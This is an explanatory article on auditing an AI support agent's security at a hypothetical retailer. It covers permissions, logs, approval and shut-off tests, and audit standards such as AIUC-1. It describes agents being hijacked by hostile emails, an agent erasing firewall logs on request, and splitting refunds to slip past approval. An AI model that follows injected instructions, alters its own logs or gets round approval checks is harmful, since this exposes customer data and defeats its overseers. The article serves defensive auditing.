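An unused permission may still be necessary. If the agent needs a table on one day a year, a 90-day window has about a 75% chance of missing that day. Brackwater might need its warranty records only when it recalls a lawnmower. Before removing a permission, the company should ask whoever runs the process what the permission is for, then remove it in a test copy and see what breaks. If the agent rarely needs a permission, the company can grant it when needed and revoke it afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend such temporary credentials for high-impact actions.

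An agent may also use permissions it doesn't need. The support console showed only three of the six tables the agent read. Suppose the model read the other three, which hold supplier data, while looking for answers. A support agent doesn't need that data, so it has unneeded access to 37 tables, although only 34 went unused. Reads caused by an attack also count as use. If a stranger had made the agent read the payment table, the unused share would have fallen to 82.5%, and access to that table would have looked necessary.

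The percentage also gives every table equal weight. Brackwater could remove 33 of the 34 unused permissions and keep only the one for the payment table. The unused share would fall from 85% to 14%, but a stranger could still steal the payment data. An auditor should list the unused permissions by name next to the percentage.

### Sampling the logs

The auditor has to check that a log is complete before sampling it. *Evidence Standards for Control Implementation*, a set of audit templates on GitHub, calls for the query used to extract the log, the period, the filters, and the expected and actual number of records. At Brackwater, the mail server can supply the expected number. If it sent 15,000 of the agent's replies in a quarter and the agent's log contains 14,850, somebody has to explain why 150 are missing from the log.

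For large logs, *Evidence Standards for Control Implementation* suggests a random sample, the first week of a quarter, or all errors plus 10% of successful events. None of these reliably catches a rare hijack. Staff can predict which week the auditor will read, and a theft through the agent looks like a successful event because every query worked. If five of 15,000 runs were thefts, a 10% sample would include at least one only 41% of the time, and a random sample of 300 runs about 10% of the time.

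It is better to search every record than a random sample for the few patterns that matter, such as a query to a table outside the three support tables or a reply to an address that no message came from. A computer can check 15,000 runs in seconds. The auditor can then use a random sample for questions that need human judgement, such as whether a reply misled the customer.

In its July 2026 *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 audit standard, argues against relying on the model's own account of its reasoning, which may not match the steps the model took. AIUC prefers a log of what the agent read, which tools it called with which inputs, whose permissions it used, who approved the action and what happened.

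The agent should not be able to alter these records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software updates and has broad write access. When a dishonest employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it does both. Brackwater's auditor should check whether the engineer's account, which can write to every table, can also change the database's own log.

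### Testing approval and shut-off

To test approval, the auditor tries to get the agent to do something that requires approval without getting it. The auditor should request a $900 refund directly, but also request two $450 refunds and try to reach the same result through another tool. Under the joint guidance, the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. If Brackwater's rule existed only in the agent's instructions, a hijacked agent could ignore it.

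Auditors also need to test the people who approve requests. A manager who approved 400 requests in a quarter, rejected none and spent four seconds on each was probably not reading them. The auditor can insert a few requests that should be refused and count how many are approved.

For the shut-off test, someone orders the agent to stop mid-task, and the auditor measures the time until its last action. The auditor uses the database and mail server logs instead of the agent's dashboard, because queued emails may still go out and scheduled jobs may start later. The auditor should also withdraw one permission while the agent is running and see whether the next request fails. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a support agent that keeps relying on stored authorization decisions after an attacker has taken over one of its components.

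At Brackwater, the quickest way to cut the agent off from the database is to disable the engineer's account. That would also lock out the engineer and any other program that uses the account, so staff might hesitate in an emergency. Stopping the agent within a minute would limit a run of mistaken refunds, but it could be too late to prevent data theft, because a hijacked agent can fetch all 200,000 customers' contact details with one query.

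### Repeating the audit after changes

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* call for independent audits at least once a year and again after significant changes. AIUC's list of changes that should lead to a new assessment includes a different model version, new instructions, tools or data sources, wider permissions, added memory, a new hosting provider, and an incident or near miss.

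When an agent changes, the auditor can usually repeat only the affected steps. A new model requires new attack tests but doesn't change the database permissions. A new tool requires the auditor to recheck the acting identity, the permissions and the attack paths. For organizations that use AI, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* also have the auditor confirm that someone tracked earlier findings until they were fixed.

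### Checking the old weaknesses

These steps describe the company with its agent. For the baseline, an auditor can use Appendix A of the joint guidance, which lists security prerequisites to meet before introducing agents. Most of them would make sense in a company with no AI. The table applies four of the prerequisites to Brackwater, with invented findings.

| Prerequisite | Before the agent | With the agent |
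|---|---|---|
| Each role has only the minimum access it needs | Fails, the engineer's account reaches 40 tables | Fails, and strangers can now exploit it |
| Credentials expire when the job is done | Fails, the database password never expires | Fails, and the agent stores the same password |
| The owner understands each component and what it may trigger | Passes | Fails, nobody tested how the model handles hostile emails |
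| The company regularly tests its incident response plan | Fails, last tested three years ago | Fails, and the plan omits the agent |

A failure in the "before" column is a legacy weakness that the agent may amplify. If Brackwater met a prerequisite before the launch but fails it afterwards, that points to new risk. The third row is an example, and cleaning up old accounts would not fix it.

The list has no pass criteria, so an auditor has to decide what "minimum access" or "strong authentication" means before looking at the evidence. Otherwise, the definitions will end up fitting whatever the company already has. A few items, such as narrowing an agent's privileges for each sub-task, apply only once there is an agent. The number of failures doesn't measure risk, because one over-permissioned account can matter more than ten missing documents. Brackwater still needs the two-by-two comparison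 to find out how much a failure contributes.

The evidence for the "before" column must date from before the agent's launch. If the agent is already running, the auditor can reconstruct the earlier state from backups of the settings and from the history of permission changes.

Brackwater's agent would be a problem even with a perfect score on Appendix A, because it can read payment details. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data.

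### What the standards require

Companies often want an audit against a published standard so that customers and insurers can rely on the result. Only one of the four main standards requires regular test attacks on the agent itself.

| Standard | What it examines | Adversarial testing of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1, July 2026 release | A particular agent and its controls | Required at least every three months |
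| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organization manages its AI | No set test |
| SOC 2 | A service company's general controls | No set test |
| NIST control overlays | Planned security controls for AI systems | No agent overlay yet |

AIUC-1 requires outside testers to try prompt injection and similar attacks every quarter. They also have to test whether the agent's tools can carry out unauthorized actions or reach restricted data. A certified company has to limit the agent's data access to what its task needs, keep activity logs and review access rights quarterly. Those reviews mainly cover which people can change or use the AI system, so they might not find an unused database permission.

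Several features that make an agent auditable are optional under AIUC-1, including a unique identity for each agent, human approval of sensitive actions, and tamper-evident logs. Brackwater would fail the standard's data access requirement today. It could apparently meet that requirement by limiting the engineer's account to three tables, even if the agent and the engineer still shared the account.

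The tests for AIUC-1 certification are fairly thorough. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, describes a review of production code, settings and logs, followed by thousands of adversarial prompts. Cursor, whose coding agent is certified, reports that the agent's tests covered unsafe commands and deleted data. However, AIUC-1's published controls set no maximum attack success rate. They require the company to record the findings, assign someone to fix them and set deadlines. A buyer who wants to know how often attacks worked has to ask for the test report.

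ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 differ in scope from AIUC-1, as Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to how an organization manages AI, including who is responsible for risks and how they are reviewed. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* sets requirements for the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. SOC 2 covers controls at service providers, such as staff access and incident handling. A Type 1 report assesses the design of those controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period of months. A Type 2 report is therefore more useful for checking a baseline, although an auditor can issue one without anyone having tested the agent by attacking it.

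NIST is still preparing its overlays, each of which adapts the agency's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes how overlay writers select and modify controls, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. The catalogue already contains penetration tests and red-team exercises, so an overlay could require them for agents and set how often to run them.

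NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page last updated in October 2026, proposes one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. So far it offers a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no draft for agents. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order in September told US agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The overlays will be voluntary for most companies, which NIST says may use as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them.

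### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate shows that an agent or organization met a list of criteria. It contains no baseline, so it can't show how much exposure the agent added. Suppose Brackwater replaced its home-made agent with a certified one from a vendor and connected it through the engineer's account. The vendor's certificate would still be valid, and a stranger's email could still reach 37 more tables than it could without an agent. AIUC warns, about its own kind of product, that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a customer has configured the system properly.

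An audit can cover less than a buyer expects. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, and with which tools and data. The vendor also chooses and pays the auditor. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test results.

Zeltser's larger worry is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. It also accredits the auditors. According to Schellman, one of those auditors, AIUC's team helps companies close gaps before it tests them. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business would lose money if certified agents caused losses.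 That gives AIUC an incentive to test properly, but the incentive grows only with the amount of insurance it sells, and a company can buy a certificate without a policy.

Agents also change between audits. If Brackwater updated its agent every two weeks, about six updates would go live between quarterly tests and 26 between annual audits. AIUC-1 requires approval for certain changes, such as a new model, major edits to the agent's instructions, or anything that changes its test performance by around 10%. New database permissions aren't among the named examples, and they might not affect test performance. Automatically comparing the agent's permissions with the audited list every day would catch them and cost far less than another audit.

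When an agent shares an engineer's account, more frequent audits won't show who used it. If the database log shows that the account read the payment table at 2:10 a.m., the query could have come from the engineer, a thief with the password, or the agent acting on a stranger's email. Giving the agent its own account would distinguish its queries from the engineer's, but auditors still couldn't identify the email behind a query unless the log linked each tool call to the message the agent was handling.

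### Whether audited controls reduce losses

Neither AIUC's submission nor Zeltser's review compares losses at certified and uncertified companies, so neither shows whether companies that pass an audit lose less money. Insurers' discounts for strong security reflect expected rather than measured reductions in claims.

A simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies would probably overstate the certificate's benefit, because companies that seek one tend to care more about security to begin with. If certification halved the yearly probability of a theft from 6% to 3%, a study would also need about 750 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year.

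Researchers could learn more from the audit findings than from the certificates, because two certified companies may have very different unused shares, shut-off times and attack success rates. An insurer could check which of these measures predicted later claims. AIUC is well placed to do this because it has both the test results and the claims, but someone else should check its analysis because it has a commercial interest.
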